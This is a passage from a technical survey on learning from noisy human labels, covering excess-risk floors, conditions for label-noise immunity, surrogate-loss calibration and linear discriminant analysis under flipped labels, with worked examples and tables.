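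With equal error rates of 30%, a* is zero and the multiplier is 2.5, so a model within 2 percentage points of the lowest human risk is within 5 points of the lowest true risk. For the cautious annotators above, if η is always at least 0.9 or at most 0.1, the multiplier is 8 and the same model is only guaranteed to be within 16 points of the lowest true risk. In both cases the true excess risk goes to zero if the human excess risk does, so there is no floor.

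The guarantee requires a learner whose human-judged error approaches the lowest that any classifier can achieve as the training set grows. Nearest-neighbour voting meets this requirement if the number of neighbours grows more slowly than the training set, but linear discriminant analysis generally does not, even under symmetric noise, because it fits a bell curve to each class and the mislabelled data no longer have that shape.

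If A comes arbitrarily close to one, no finite multiplier works. Cannings and colleagues show that the true excess still goes to zero unless some inputs have exactly tied labels and a clear correct answer, in which case the limiting excess is at most those inputs' share of the population. In the tied version of the running example, this bound is 20%, and the error of a majority vote settles at 10%.

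### More than two classes

With more than two classes, it also matters which wrong label is given, since a 7 could be misread as a 1 or a 4. Zhu and colleagues describe the errors at each input with a table of the probability of each label given each true class. They then ask which tables guarantee that the most probable label is also the most probable class.

If each input has one certain correct label, wrong labels leave the best predictor unchanged exactly when the correct label is the most frequent one at every input. With ten classes, almost 90% of the labels could be wrong if the errors are spread evenly, because the correct label could have a frequency of 11% while each wrong label has just under 10%. But if every misread 7 is labelled as a 1, the limit on the error rate for 7s is 50%, as it is with two classes.

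The requirement is stricter if the truth is uncertain and immunity has to hold for any distribution of true classes. At each input, every wrong label must then have the same probability u, whatever the true class, and u must be below 1/K, where K is the number of classes. The probability of label j is then

η̃ⱼ = (1 − Ku)ηⱼ + u,

which keeps the classes in the same order. Earlier work had shown that evenly spread errors are harmless. Zhu and colleagues prove that no other pattern is harmless for every distribution. Their proof tries a few demanding cases. For example, if all classes are equally probable, all labels must be equally probable too. If one class is impossible and the rest are equally probable, the labels for the rest must stay tied. Repeating this for each class forces all the error probabilities to be equal.

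Suppose an input has three possible classes with probabilities 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25. If people label a fifth of the first class as the second and make no other mistakes, the label probabilities become 0.32, 0.43 and 0.25. Only 8% of the labels are wrong, but the best answer changes from the first class to the second. If people instead give each of the two wrong labels with probability 0.2, whatever the true class, 40% of the labels are wrong and the probabilities become 0.36, 0.34 and 0.30. The first class is still the best answer. Uneven errors can also leave the best answer unchanged. If the class probabilities were 0.90, 0.05 and 0.05, the first class would stay well ahead despite the uneven errors.

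Zhu and colleagues checked the thresholds in simulations with evenly spread errors. For two classes, they drew 200 points from each of two overlapping clouds and fitted a logistic regression. For ten classes, they trained a small neural network on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. The table gives average accuracy on correctly labelled test data.

| Wrong labels in training | Two classes | Ten classes |
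|---|---|---|
| 0% | 92.1% | 99.0% |
| 40% | 89.2% | 98.3% |
| 50% | 65.1% | 98.0% |
| 55% | 20.4% | 97.6% |
| 80% | 8.3% | 91.3% |
| 85% | 8.5% | 84.9% |
| 90% | 8.2% | 9.1% |
| 95% | 8.2% | 0.1% |

Accuracy collapses near 50% noise with two classes and near 90% with ten, as the theory predicts. Above these noise levels, the correct label is the least frequent one, so a model that fits the labels well is nearly always wrong. The two-class accuracy of 65.1% at 50% noise is mostly luck, because labels that are wrong half the time contain no information about two classes. Individual runs at that noise level ranged from 50% to 80%. The two-class averages also rest on fewer than five separate runs, since two of the five published runs have identical results at every noise level.

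The decline before the threshold is due to estimation error. At 85% noise with ten classes, the correct label appears 15% of the time and each wrong label about 9.4%. A learner can still identify the correct label from this gap, but it needs more data than at lower noise levels.

### Immunity depends on the true loss

The results so far use the 0–1 loss, which weights both kinds of mistake equally. Suppose instead that blocking a genuine email is nine times as bad as letting spam through. The filter should then block an email only if its probability of being spam is above 0.9. Menon and colleagues show that, under symmetric noise, η is above a threshold t exactly when η̃ is above t + ρ(1 − 2t), so the two thresholds are equal only at t = ½.

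With ρ = 0.2, the correct threshold for η̃ is 0.74, but a filter that minimises the same weighted loss on human labels uses 0.9. Because people mislabel 20% of spam, η̃ can't exceed 0.8, so the filter blocks nothing, not even messages certain to be spam. A developer who knew ρ could lower the threshold to 0.74. If ρ varies between inputs in an unknown way, no single threshold is right. Menon and colleagues note that their guarantee also fails for balanced error, which averages the error rates of the two classes, and for the F-score, a common measure for tasks with few positives.

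Squared error has a different condition for immunity. For a prediction f(x), the expected squared error against the labels is

E[(f − S)² | X] = (f − E[S | X])² + Var(S | X).

The variance does not depend on the prediction, so the best prediction is the average label, E[S | X]. If S = Y* + ε and the error ε averages zero at every input, the average label equals the average true target, and the best predictor is unchanged. Essay graders who are equally likely to mark three points too high or three points too low lead to the same best predictor as perfect graders. At least for squared error, zero-mean noise therefore adds nothing to the floor, which contradicts the share that Rodriguez Dominguez assigns to annotation noise.

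The errors must average zero at each input, not just overall. Suppose half the essays are long and half are short, and graders mark long essays one point too high and short ones one point too low. The errors cancel overall, but a predictor that can tell the lengths apart learns both biases and has an excess-risk floor of 1.

Sudjianto and Burakov (2026), in *Teacher Supervision, Fixed Representations and Calibration*, calculate both effects exactly for linear regression. They study a model trained on another model's answers, but the algebra is the same if the answers come from people. With d normally distributed inputs and n examples, the expected excess true risk is

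B + τ²d/(n − d − 1),

where B is the average squared systematic error and τ² is the variance of the random error. With ten inputs, the second term falls from 0.1τ² at 111 examples to 0.01τ² at 1,011, while B stays the same. Slightly biased answers can still be the better choice for a small sample if they are less noisy than real outcomes. For example, if B is 0.01, τ² is 0.5 and real outcomes have a noise variance of 1, the biased answers give a lower risk up to about 510 examples.

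Errors from symmetric label flips do not average to zero. Suppose the true answer is certain, either 0 or 1, and people flip 20% of labels in each class. If the true answer is 1, a flip can only lower the label, so the average error is −0.2. A model that predicts probabilities learns 0.8 for a true positive and 0.2 for a true negative. Rounding these gives the correct class every time, so the floor is zero under the 0–1 loss. Under squared error, each prediction misses the true answer by 0.2, so the floor is 0.2² = 0.04.

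Label errors that average zero can also be harmful when the loss is not squared error. Suppose an essay deserves a 7, and graders give it 6 with probability 0.6 and 8.5 with probability 0.4. The average grade is 7, so minimising squared error gives the right prediction. If the model is trained with absolute error and the user also measures absolute error, the best fit to the labels is their median, 6. This is one point below the true score, so the floor is one point.

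### The cost of lost information

Human labels can lose information about the true target without creating a floor. Suppose both classes are equally common and symmetric noise makes people mislabel 20% of cases. Each label then carries about 0.28 bits of information about the answer, compared with one bit for a label that is always right, but the best classifier is unchanged. This contradicts Rodriguez Dominguez's claim that a floor exists whenever human labels fail to convey everything about the target. It does not contradict the floor theorem, which assumes minimiser separation, a condition that does not hold here.

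Wrong labels carry less information, so the predictor needs more of them. If the truth is certain and 20% of labels are wrong, a majority vote needs 13 labels to be right with 99% probability. If 40% are wrong, it needs about ten times as many. Cannings and colleagues find a similar effect for votes among nearby examples. Symmetric noise with error rate ρ multiplies the main part of the excess risk due to random variation by 1/(1 − 2ρ)², which is 6.25 at an error rate of 30% and 100 at 45%.

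Some errors even reduce the number of labels needed. Suppose 60% of cases that look a certain way are positive, and people judge partly by appearance, so they mislabel 13% of the negatives but only 7% of the positives. Then 61% of the labels are positive, so a label matches the more probable class slightly more often than the true answer does. For one such pattern of errors with five input variables, Cannings and colleagues calculate that the excess risk of a vote among nearby examples tends to 0.92 times its value with correct labels. With symmetric errors at a rate of 10%, it tends to 1.22 times that value. Their simulations agreed well with the first figure and slightly less well with the second.

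## When do label errors change the best predictor, and how large is the floor?

Label errors change the best predictor wherever the best answer according to people's labels differs from the best answer according to the truth. In the running example, this happens only for forged bank notices, which most people take for genuine. The size of the floor depends on how common such inputs are and how much the wrong answer increases the true expected loss at each one. If the model class is unrestricted, so that a predictor can give any answer at any input, simple formulas give the exact floor for the 0–1 loss and for squared error.

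### The floor with two classes

At input x, the true target is positive with probability η(x), and the human label is positive with probability η̃(x). Predicting "positive" is wrong with probability 1 − η, and predicting "negative" is wrong with probability η. Predicting the less probable target therefore raises the error probability by |2η − 1|. For example, if η is 0.7, "positive" is wrong 30% of the time and "negative" 70%, so predicting "negative" adds 0.4 to the error probability.

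The predictor that best fits the labels answers "positive" wherever η̃ is above ½. It gives the less probable answer only where η and η̃ lie on opposite sides of ½. Let D(x) be 1 at those inputs and 0 elsewhere. Then

γ = E[ |2η(X) − 1| · D(X) ].

In the running example, D is 1 only for forged notices, where η is 1 and η̃ is 0.4. These make up 20% of the emails and the extra error on each is 1, so γ is 0.20, as before. The formula does not depend on how far η̃ is from ½, so the floor would still be 0.20 if only 1% of people recognised the forgeries.

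Exactly tied labels can push a trained model above γ. Cannings and colleagues show that if the model's human-judged error approaches the lowest possible, the ties add at most the share of inputs that have them.

With more than two classes, each input's contribution to the floor is the true probability of its most probable class minus the true probability of the class people most often give it. In the earlier three-class example, where people labelled a fifth of the first class as the second, the contribution is only 0.40 − 0.35 = 0.05.

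### Missed positives

Suppose annotators miss 40% of true positives and make no other error. Then η̃ = 0.6η, which is above ½ only when η exceeds 5/6. The best-fitting classifier therefore answers "positive" only when the true probability is above about 83%.

| η | η̃ | Wrong labels | Answer that best fits the labels | Excess true risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.24 | 16% | negative (right) | 0 |
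| 0.55 | 0.33 | 22% | negative (wrong) | 0.1 |
| 0.7 | 0.42 | 28% | negative (wrong) | 0.4 |
| 0.8 | 0.48 | 32% | negative (wrong) | 0.6 |
| 0.9 | 0.54 | 36% | positive (right) | 0 |
| 1 | 0.60 | 40% | positive (right) | 0 |

The inputs with the most wrong labels add nothing to the floor. If every input determines its true label, η is always 0 or 1 and the same errors cause no floor.

A model with more informative inputs can therefore have a smaller floor. Suppose η is 0.7 for some patients given their symptoms, while a scan determines every diagnosis, and annotators miss 40% of positives whatever the scan shows. A model trained on the symptoms has an excess risk of 0.4 on those patients, and a model trained on the scans has none. In the evening newsletter example, extra information had the opposite effect because it helped the model predict people's mistakes.

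To see how the floor grows with the miss rate, suppose η is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. The lowest possible true risk is then 0.25.

| Positives missed | Wrong labels overall | "Positive" only if η exceeds | Floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5% | 0.556 | 0.003 |
| 20% | 10% | 0.625 | 0.016 |
| 40% | 20% | 0.833 | 0.111 |
| 50% | 25% | 1 | 0.250 |

Raising the share of missed positives from 10% to 20% multiplies the floor by about five. A low miss rate changes the prediction only at inputs where η is just above ½, and a wrong prediction there adds little to the true error. As the miss rate rises, the classifier also gets clearer cases wrong, and at 50% it never predicts "positive".

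Nearest-neighbour voting has the same problem. *Fast Rates for a kNN Classifier Robust to Unknown Asymmetric Label Noise* notes that the method is no longer consistent when label error rates differ between the classes, so its true risk need not approach the lowest possible as the sample grows.

A learner that knows the error rates can avoid this floor. Zhu, Zhang and Ren (2026), in *Model-agnostic information transfer and fusion for classification with label noise*, study medical images with a large set of unreliable labels and a small set that experts have checked. They estimate the error rates from the checked set, then move the threshold for η̃ from ½ to ½ + (ρ₀ − ρ₁)/2, where ρ₁ is the rate of missed positives and ρ₀ the rate of false alarms. With 40% of positives missed and no false alarms, the corrected threshold is 0.3, which η̃ exceeds exactly when η exceeds ½. The floor of 0.111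 in the table therefore applies to training that does not correct for label errors.

### Squared error

Recall that under squared error the best fit to the labels is the average label, E[S | X]. Suppose the input determines the true target, so that Y* = f*(X). The true risk of a predictor f is then E[(f(X) − f*(X))²], which is zero for f* itself. Substituting the average label for f gives the floor:

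γ = E[(E[S | X] − f*(X))²].

If the input does not fully determine the target Y*, E[Y* | X] replaces f*(X). The remaining variation in Y* adds the same amount to every predictor's risk, so it cancels out of the excess risk.

Any systematic error contributes to the floor, however small, because squared error has no threshold like the ½ in classification. Squaring also makes large errors count for more. The floor is 1 if graders mark every essay one point too high, and it is also 1 if they mark 1% of essays ten points too high and the rest correctly.

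The mean squared error of the labels themselves is

E[(S − f*(X))²] = γ + E[Var(S | X)],

so the floor cannot exceed it. Graders who are equally likely to be three points too high or too low have a mean squared error of 9, all of it variance, and the floor is zero. If their marks are always three points too high, the mean squared error is again 9, but now all of it is floor. Measuring how far labels are from the truth on average does not distinguish these cases. Collecting several labels for each input does help, because random errors then show up as disagreement.

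### Does the floor split into three parts?

Rodriguez Dominguez writes the floor as a sum,

γ = γ_noise + γ_pref + γ_sem,

with parts for annotation noise, distorted preferences and the compression that the answer format imposes (semantic compression). The paper asserts this split for all six of its mathematical frameworks but does not derive it. The squared-error formula provides a test, using the paper's own illustrative model of a label: S = Y* + ε + b(X) + (q(Y*) − Y*).

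Let s(X) be the shift due to compression, q(f*(X)) − f*(X). The random error ε averages zero at every input, so the average label differs from the truth by b + s, and

γ = E[(b + s)²] = E[b²] + E[s²] + 2E[bs].

As before, zero-mean noise adds nothing. The other two terms do not simply add up either, because 2E[bs] depends on both distortions together. Suppose every essay deserves a 7, and the grading form accepts only even numbers. Rounding up gives s = +1 and rounding down gives s = −1. Graders may also be lenient or harsh by one point:

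| Graders' bias b | Compression s | Sum of the separate floors | Actual floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | −1 | 2 | 0 |
| +1 | +1 | 2 | 4 |
| +1 on half the essays, −1 on the rest | +1 | 2 | 2 |

The sum is correct in the last row only because b and s are unrelated and b averages zero, so the cross term is zero. Assigning the cross term to one of the parts would make the other rows add up, but then a part can be negative. In the first row, removing the graders' leniency would raise the floor from 0 to 1.

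Noise can remove a floor that compression would otherwise cause. Suppose an essay deserves 7.4 and the form accepts only whole numbers. Careful graders all write 7, which gives a squared error of 0.16. If instead their impressions vary evenly between 6.9 and 7.9 before they round, 60% write 7 and 40% write 8. The average is then 7.4, so the essay adds nothing to the floor. Rodriguez Dominguez's formula does not capture this effect because it rounds the true score and adds the noise afterwards.

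The split also fails under the 0–1 loss. Suppose 30% of people mistake forged bank notices for genuine ones because they do not know what the bank's address looks like, and a different 30% make the same mistake because the labelling form cuts off the sender's name. Either problem alone leaves 70% of the labels correct, so the floor is zero. Together they leave 40% correct, and the floor is 0.20. The three parts are still a reasonable list of what can go wrong with labels, but measuring each one separately and adding the results will not give the floor.

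### Relative signal strength

The exact classification formula requires knowing η and η̃ everywhere. In *Label Noise*, Zhu and colleagues ask what someone can guarantee with less knowledge. Their main tool is relative signal strength, which compares how clearly the labels favour the right class with how clearly the truth does. With two classes it is

M(x) = (η̃ − ½)/(η − ½),

or zero if this ratio is negative. In the running example it is 0.8 for advertisements, 0.4 for newsletters and zero for forged notices. It exceeds 1 if the labels are clearer than the truth. For example, η = 0.60 and η̃ = 0.61 give a strength of 1.1.

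With more classes, the definition compares the most probable class with each class j in turn and takes the smallest ratio:

M(x) = min over j of (maxᵢ η̃ᵢ − η̃ⱼ)/(maxᵢ ηᵢ − ηⱼ).

Zhu and colleagues count 0/0 as infinite, so comparing the right class with itself has no effect. In one of their examples, the second of three classes is certainly correct, and the labels fall on the three classes with probabilities 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1. The second class leads the first by 0.3 in label probability and by 1 in true probability, a ratio of 0.3. It leads the third by 0.5 and 1, a ratio of 0.5. The relative signal strength is the smaller ratio, 0.3, and it would be zero if every label fell on the third class.

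Relative signal strength concerns only which class comes first, so labels that are closer to the truth overall can have a weaker signal. In another example, the true probabilities are 0.05, 0.70 and 0.25. One set of labels has frequencies 0.25, 0.70 and 0.05, and another has 0.10, 0.60 and 0.30. The second set is much closer to the truth by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between distributions (about 0.03, against 0.32). But its relative signal strength is slightly lower (0.67, against 0.69) because its most frequent class has a smaller lead over the runner-up.

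Signal strength matters because it limits the harm from an imperfect fit. Where it exceeds some number κ, a wrong answer adds less than 1/κ times as much to the true risk as it adds to the human risk. Elsewhere a wrong answer can add at most 1. Every classifier therefore satisfies

excess true risk ≤ share of inputs with strength κ or less + (1/κ) × excess human risk,

where both excesses are relative to the best classifier of any kind. This extends the bound of Cannings and colleagues to problems in which labels mislead at some inputs. In the running example, setting κ just below 0.4 leaves only forged notices in the weak region. A filter whose human risk is within 0.01 of the minimum then has an excess true risk of at most about 0.2 + 0.01/0.4 = 0.225.

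### Is it safe to ignore the noise?

Let ε now be an upper limit on the share of inputs with relative signal strength κ or less. Zhu and colleagues study a learner that ignores label noise altogether and picks the classifier that contradicts the fewest training labels. If the model class contains the classifier that best fits the labels in the whole population, the learner's expected excess true risk is at most

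ε + a term that shrinks like (1/κ)√(V/n).

V measures the complexity of the model class, n is the number of labels, and the rate leaves out logarithmic factors. As n grows, only ε remains.

They also prove a lower bound. Whatever learning rule someone chooses, some problem with K classes and a weak region of at most ε gives it an expected excess of at least

((K − 1)/K) · ε + a term that shrinks like (1/κ)√(1/n).

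The first part comes from inputs with total probability ε where every label is class 1 whatever the true class, so the labels there carry no information about the truth. If the true class is equally likely to be any of the K classes, every rule is wrong on these inputs with probability (K − 1)/K. Every rule therefore has an error probability of at least (K − 1)/K there for at least one true class. This is the two-point argument extended to many classes.

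For ten classes the constant terms are 0.9ε and ε, so no rule can have a much better worst case than ignoring the noise. For two classes they are ε/2 and ε. The gap arises because a learner that knew where the signal was weak could guess at random there. This requires knowing where the weak region is, not only that it exists. In the running example, where ε = 0.2, guessing at random on forged notices would give an error of 0.10, while following the labels would give 0.20.

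Ignoring the noise is nearly optimal in this sense because the guarantee has to cover every problem with the same ε and κ. Overruling the labels helps where most people are wrong, but it does equal harm in another problem where the same labels are right. A developer who knows more about a particular problem may be able to rule out some of the others. Someone who learns from the bank that the notices are forged can correct the spam filter and remove the floor. Someone who knows that annotators miss 40% of positives and raise no false alarms can use the threshold of 0.3. Ignoring the noise in either case leaves an avoidable floor. This is consistent with the theorem, which covers learners that have only the labels.

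ε is not an estimate of the floor either, because it includes inputs where the labels favour the right class by a small margin, and a learner eventually gets those right. Zhu and colleagues remove these inputs in a further theorem, which assumes that inputs with a positive but very weak signal are rare. The constant term is then exactly the share of inputs where the labels and the truth favour different classes, although the other term shrinks more slowly. Even this share can exceed the floor, because it counts every wrong answer as 1, while a wrong answer adds only |2η − 1| to the excess risk.

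These quantities can differ widely. In the example with η spread evenly and 40% of positives missed, the strength is 0.1 or less on 40% of inputs, the more likely label is the wrong class on 33% of inputs, and the floor is 0.11.

### How much does the share of wrong labels reveal?

Im and Grigas's upper bound has the constant term 3Cρ, where ρ limits the sum of the two error rates at any input and C limits how much a changed label can change the loss. They also prove that for every learner there is a problem in which the expected excess under the 0–1 loss is at least ρ/16, however many labels the learner has. They conclude that ignoring the noise achieves the best possible dependence on ρ. But both bounds describe worst cases, and their constants differ by a factor of 48 under the 0–1 loss, where C is 1.

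The lower bound comes from a population with three kinds of input. The first is always positive, the second is always negative, and the third makes up three quarters of the population. When ρ = 0.4, in one version of the problem the third kind is positive with probability 0.625 and annotators miss 20% of its positives. In the other version, it is positive with probability 0.375 and annotators wrongly flag 20% of its negatives. Half of its labels are positive in both versions, so the labels cannot be used to tell which version is true. The first two kinds do not help, because annotators' error rates on them cannot be used to infer their error rates on the third.

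A wrong answer on the third kind has an excess risk of 0.25. A classifier that is right in one version is wrong in the other, so its average excess risk over the two versions is at least 0.75 × 0.25 / 2, or about 0.094. The published bound is only 0.025, because Im and Grigas use a general inequality that understates how often a learner must fail here.

Their ρ is a poor guide to the size of the floor in most problems, because the worst inputs determine ρ, however rare they are. If the two error rates add up to 0.9 on one input in a thousand and annotators make no mistakes on the others, ρ is 0.9, but the floor in an unrestricted class is at most 0.001.

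The overall share of wrong labels, p, gives a tighter limit. If training uses the loss that matters to the user, the true risk and the human risk of any predictor differ only because of the mislabelled cases, so they differ by at most Cp. Switching from the most accurate predictor in the class to the one that best fits the labels cannot raise the human risk. It can therefore raise the true risk by at most 2Cp:

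γ ≤ 2Cp.

This holds in every model class. In the running example, p is 0.26, so the limit is 0.52. This is much closer to the floor of 0.20 than Im and Grigas's limit of 1.8.

The factor of 2 is necessary. Suppose that every case has a certain answer and exactly 10% of labels are wrong. In an unrestricted class, the floor depends on where the errors fall:

| Where the wrong labels are | Floor |
|---|---|
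| Spread evenly over all inputs | 0 |
| All labels wrong on a tenth of the inputs | 0.10 |
| Just over half the labels wrong on almost a fifth of the inputs | almost 0.20 |

In the last row, the trained model is wrong almost twice as often as the annotators. On the difficult inputs, the annotators still give the right answer nearly half the time, but the model follows their majority answer and is always wrong.

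*Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise* (Diochnos, 2026) draws a similar contrast. Random errors at a constant rate cause no floor, but an adversary who corrupts a modest share of the data can make empirical risk minimisation choose a disastrous classifier. Human errors usually fall between these extremes, because people don't intend to mislead the model but tend to mislabel the same cases.

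The floor can be far below the share of wrong labels. In the noisiest version of CIFAR-10N, a collection of small photographs that people labelled using ten classes, 40.21% of the labels are wrong. Zhu and colleagues trained one simple classifier on the correct labels and another on the noisy ones, and used their predicted probabilities as estimates of η and η̃. They estimate that the labels favour the wrong class on at most 4% of the images. If that is right, the floor in an unrestricted class is at most 0.04, whereas the limit of 2p is about 0.80. They describe the 4% as a conjecture, and it depends on how well the two classifiers estimate the probabilities.

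## What do the training loss and the model class add or remove?

The exact floors above assume that training minimises the loss the user cares about and can produce any predictor. Most training instead minimises a surrogate loss over a limited class of predictors, such as weighted sums of a fixed set of features. A floor can then exist even when every label is correct, and label noise that leaves the Bayes classifier unchanged can still make the trained model less accurate. A limited class can also help, because it may be unable to reproduce the labellers' mistakes.

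### Calibrated surrogate losses

Suppose for now that all labels are correct, with +1 for spam and −1 for not spam. A filter gives each email a score, and the sign of the score is its answer. The margin z is the label times the score, so it is positive when the answer is right. The 0–1 loss depends only on the sign of z, so training replaces it with a function φ(z) that falls gradually as the margin grows. Common choices are the exponential loss e^(−z), the logistic loss ln(1 + e^(−z)), and the hinge loss max(0, 1 − z).

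A surrogate is useful only if minimising it leads to the right answers. At an input where the probability of spam is η, a score s has the expected surrogate loss

ηφ(s) + (1 − η)φ(−s).

The slope of this expression at s = 0 is (2η − 1)φ′(0). If φ′(0) is negative and η is above ½, the slope is negative, so a slightly positive score beats a score of zero. If φ is also convex, every negative score does worse than a score of zero, so the best score is positive, which is the correct sign. Theorists call a loss with this property calibrated. Bartlett, Jordan and McAuliffe (2006) proved that a convex φ is calibrated exactly when it is differentiable at zero and has a negative slope there. All three losses above meet this condition.

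### From surrogate risk to true error

Calibration concerns the exact minimiser, which training only approaches. Zhang (2004) and Bartlett and colleagues therefore proved bounds of the form

Ψ(excess true risk) ≤ excess surrogate risk,

where each excess is relative to the best predictor of any kind. Frank (2025), in *Adversarial Surrogate Risk Bounds for Binary Classification*, gives the formula for convex losses:

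Ψ(θ) = φ(0) − C((1 + θ)/2),

where C(η) is the lowest expected surrogate loss that any score achieves at an input with probability η.

The formula comes from comparing how much a wrong answer adds to the risk under each of the two losses. Suppose a wrong answer at some input raises the error probability by θ. The more probable class there has probability (1 + θ)/2, so the best score has expected surrogate loss C((1 + θ)/2). A score with the wrong sign has expected surrogate loss at least φ(0), by the argument about slopes. A wrong answer therefore adds θ to the true risk and at least Ψ(θ) to the surrogate risk. Because Ψ is convex, the inequality still holds after averaging over inputs.

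For the exponential loss, the best score is ½ ln(η/(1 − η)), and its expected loss is 2√(η(1 − η)). Substituting η = (1 + θ)/2 gives √(1 − θ²), and φ(0) is 1, so

Ψ(θ) = 1 − √(1 − θ²).

For the exponential loss, Ψ(θ) is about θ²/2 when θ is small. If training gets within 0.005 of the lowest exponential loss, the excess true risk is at most about 0.10. Halving that bound to 0.05 requires getting four times as close. For the hinge loss, Ψ(θ) is θ, so a surrogate excess of 0.005 guarantees a true excess of at most 0.005. *A Universal Growth Rate for Learning with Smooth Surrogate Losses* (Mao, Mohri and Zhong, 2024) proves that for smooth losses in general, the bound on true excess scales with the square root of the surrogate excess. This includes the logistic loss that developers normally use to train neural networks.

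The same bounds apply to human labels, with the human-judged error rate in place of the true one. So in an unrestricted class, a calibrated surrogate leads to the classifier that predicts the majority label at each input, just as the 0–1 loss would. Apart from exact ties, the floors from the previous section stay the same.

### A limited class with perfect labels

The guarantee compares a model with the best predictor of any kind, so it is of little use for a class that does not contain that predictor. Suppose 70% of emails have one link and are spam, 30% have five links and are genuine, and all labels are correct. A filter multiplies the number of links by a single weight w and classifies an email as spam if the result is positive. This filter can only call everything spam, with a true risk of 0.30, or nothing spam, with a true risk of 0.70.

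Under the hinge loss, w = 0 gives a risk of 1. Lowering w to −0.2 gives the genuine emails a score of −1, which removes all their loss, and raises the loss on each spam email only from 1 to 1.2. The risk is then 0.7 × 1.2 = 0.84, the lowest in the class. The trained filter calls nothing spam, so its excess true risk is 0.40. Other calibrated convex losses also produce a filter that calls nothing spam, because each genuine email, with its five links, has five times as much influence as a spam email on the slope at w = 0. This outweighs the smaller number of genuine emails.

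An H-consistency bound is a guarantee for a particular class (H is the usual letter for what is called F here). It limits a predictor's excess true risk within the class by a function of its excess surrogate risk within the class. Mao and colleagues explain that such bounds generally need a correction, the minimizability gap. For a given loss, this is the lowest risk that any single member of the class achieves, minus the average risk if one could pick a different member for each input. Their general bound is

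excess true risk + M₀₁ ≤ Γ(excess surrogate risk + M_φ),

where M₀₁ and M_φ are the gaps for the 0–1 loss and the surrogate, and Γ depends on the surrogate.

In the link-counting example, choosing w separately for each kind of email would classify every email correctly and bring the hinge loss to zero. The gaps are therefore 0.30 for the classification error and 0.84 for the hinge loss. Since Γ(t) = t for the hinge loss, the bound limits the trained filter's excess error to 0.84 − 0.30 = 0.54. The actual excess is 0.40. Further training cannot reduce the 0.54, because it comes from the model class and the loss. In an unrestricted class, both gaps are zero and the bound has the earlier form.

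A loss with a guarantee for unrestricted classes is therefore not always the better choice. *Fundamental Novel Consistency Theory* cites experiments from 2013 in which losses consistent only for the class in use did much better than a loss consistent for the unrestricted class.

### Surrogates that fail in any class

Some surrogates in current use lack even the unrestricted guarantee. Marchant, Cullen and colleagues (2025), in *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates*, studied a method for estimating how badly a model might do on new, unlabelled data. Developers train a second model, the critic, to agree with the first on the original data and disagree with it on the new data. The better the critic does both, the more the first model's error could have grown. The true objective counts disagreements, which again gives an optimiser no slope, so developers instead use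 a cross-entropy loss for agreement and another smooth loss for disagreement. Marchant and colleagues proved that two published combinations are inconsistent, although every loss in them is convex and differentiable.

The best critic disagrees with the first model wherever an input is more common in the new data than in the original data. Rosenfeld and Garg's surrogate sets a higher threshold because its agreement and disagreement losses are mismatched. With ten classes and equal scores, the agreement loss has a slope of 0.9 and the disagreement loss a slope of 0.5, so the critic disagrees only where an input is more than 1.8 times as common in the new data. This makes the first model look safer than it is. Marchant and colleagues designed a consistent replacement and found a larger discrepancy with it in almost 80% of the scenarios they tested.

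A loss can also be sound for a different task from the one that matters. De Waele, Dembczyński and colleagues (2026), in *On objective mismatch in molecular retrieval from tandem mass spectrometry*, examine models that predict a molecule's "fingerprint", a string of bits for its chemical features, and then look up the most similar molecule in a database. In their example, four molecules are possible:

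| Fingerprint | Probability |
|---|---|
| 11000 | 0.05 |
| 10100 | 0.25 |
| 10010 | 0.30 |
| 11001 | 0.40 |

The first bit is always 1 and each of the others is more likely to be 0, so the most accurate bit-by-bit prediction is 10000, which matches no candidate's fingerprint. The usual similarity measure divides the number of bits set in both strings by the number set in either. It gives 10000 a similarity of 1/2 to each of the first three molecules and 1/3 to the last, so the lookup ranks the most probable molecule last. De Waele and colleagues found the same kind of trade-off on two real datasets, where the losses that gave the most accurate fingerprints did not lead to the right molecule most often.

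### Symmetric noise and linear discriminant analysis

Symmetric label noise at a constant rate causes no excess-risk floor under the 0–1 loss in any model class, but it can cause one under a surrogate loss when the model class is restricted.

Cannings and colleagues show the effect in a simulation with two overlapping clouds of points in the plane, each normally distributed with a variance of 1 in each direction. Negatives make up 90% of the population and centre on (−1, 0), and positives make up 10% and centre on (1, 0). The best possible classifier labels points positive if they lie to the right of a vertical line, and it errs on 7.0% of cases. Cannings and colleagues flipped 30% of the training labels and trained three kinds of classifier on growing samples. The error rates of nearest-neighbour voting and of support vector machines, which minimise the hinge loss over a very flexible class,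 moved towards 7.0%. The error rate of linear discriminant analysis (LDA) stayed above 7.0%, although LDA had done best of the three with correct labels.

LDA estimates each class's share, its centre and the spread that the classes have in common. It then draws the straight boundary that would be best if both classes were normal with those values. Flipped labels distort every estimate. Because negatives are so common, 27% of the population are negatives with a positive label and only 7% are positives with a positive label. Nearly four in five "positives" in the training data are therefore really negatives. Theorem 6 of Cannings and colleagues gives the boundary that LDA approaches with unlimited data, and the following values come from applying it to their simulation:

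| | Correct labels | 30% flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Share labelled positive | 10% | 34% |
| Horizontal centre of "positives" | 1 | −0.59 |
| Horizontal centre of "negatives" | −1 | −0.91 |
| Horizontal variance within a class | 1 | 1.34 |
| Position of the boundary | 1.10 | 2.02 |
| True positives found | 46.1% | 15.5% |
| True error | 7.0% | 8.6% |

The floor is about 1.6 percentage points. This is half of the improvement LDA can achieve here over a classifier that never answers "positive", which errs on 10% of cases.

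By the formula for symmetric noise, most labels are still positive exactly where most cases are truly positive, to the right of 1.10, so the correct boundary can still be recovered from the labels. But the probability of a positive label levels off at 0.3 on the far left and 0.7 on the far right, while LDA assumes that it runs from 0 to 1. The S-shaped curve that LDA fits is therefore much too shallow and crosses ½ in the wrong place. A flexible learner can fit the flattened curve. The class of straight boundaries also contains the best classifier, and choosing the one that disagrees with the fewest labels would find it, so the restriction to straight boundaries does not cause the error by itself.

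Under symmetric noise, LDA's boundary keeps the right direction, and if the classes are equally common it also keeps the right position. If they are not, the position is right only when the errors in the estimates cancel, which happens at just one distance between the classes for each noise rate and pair of class shares. Among the flexible learners, the consistency result for support vector machines assumes bounded inputs and a penalty that weakens as the data grow, but the simulation used normally distributed classes, which are unbounded, and a fixed penalty.

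### Boosting

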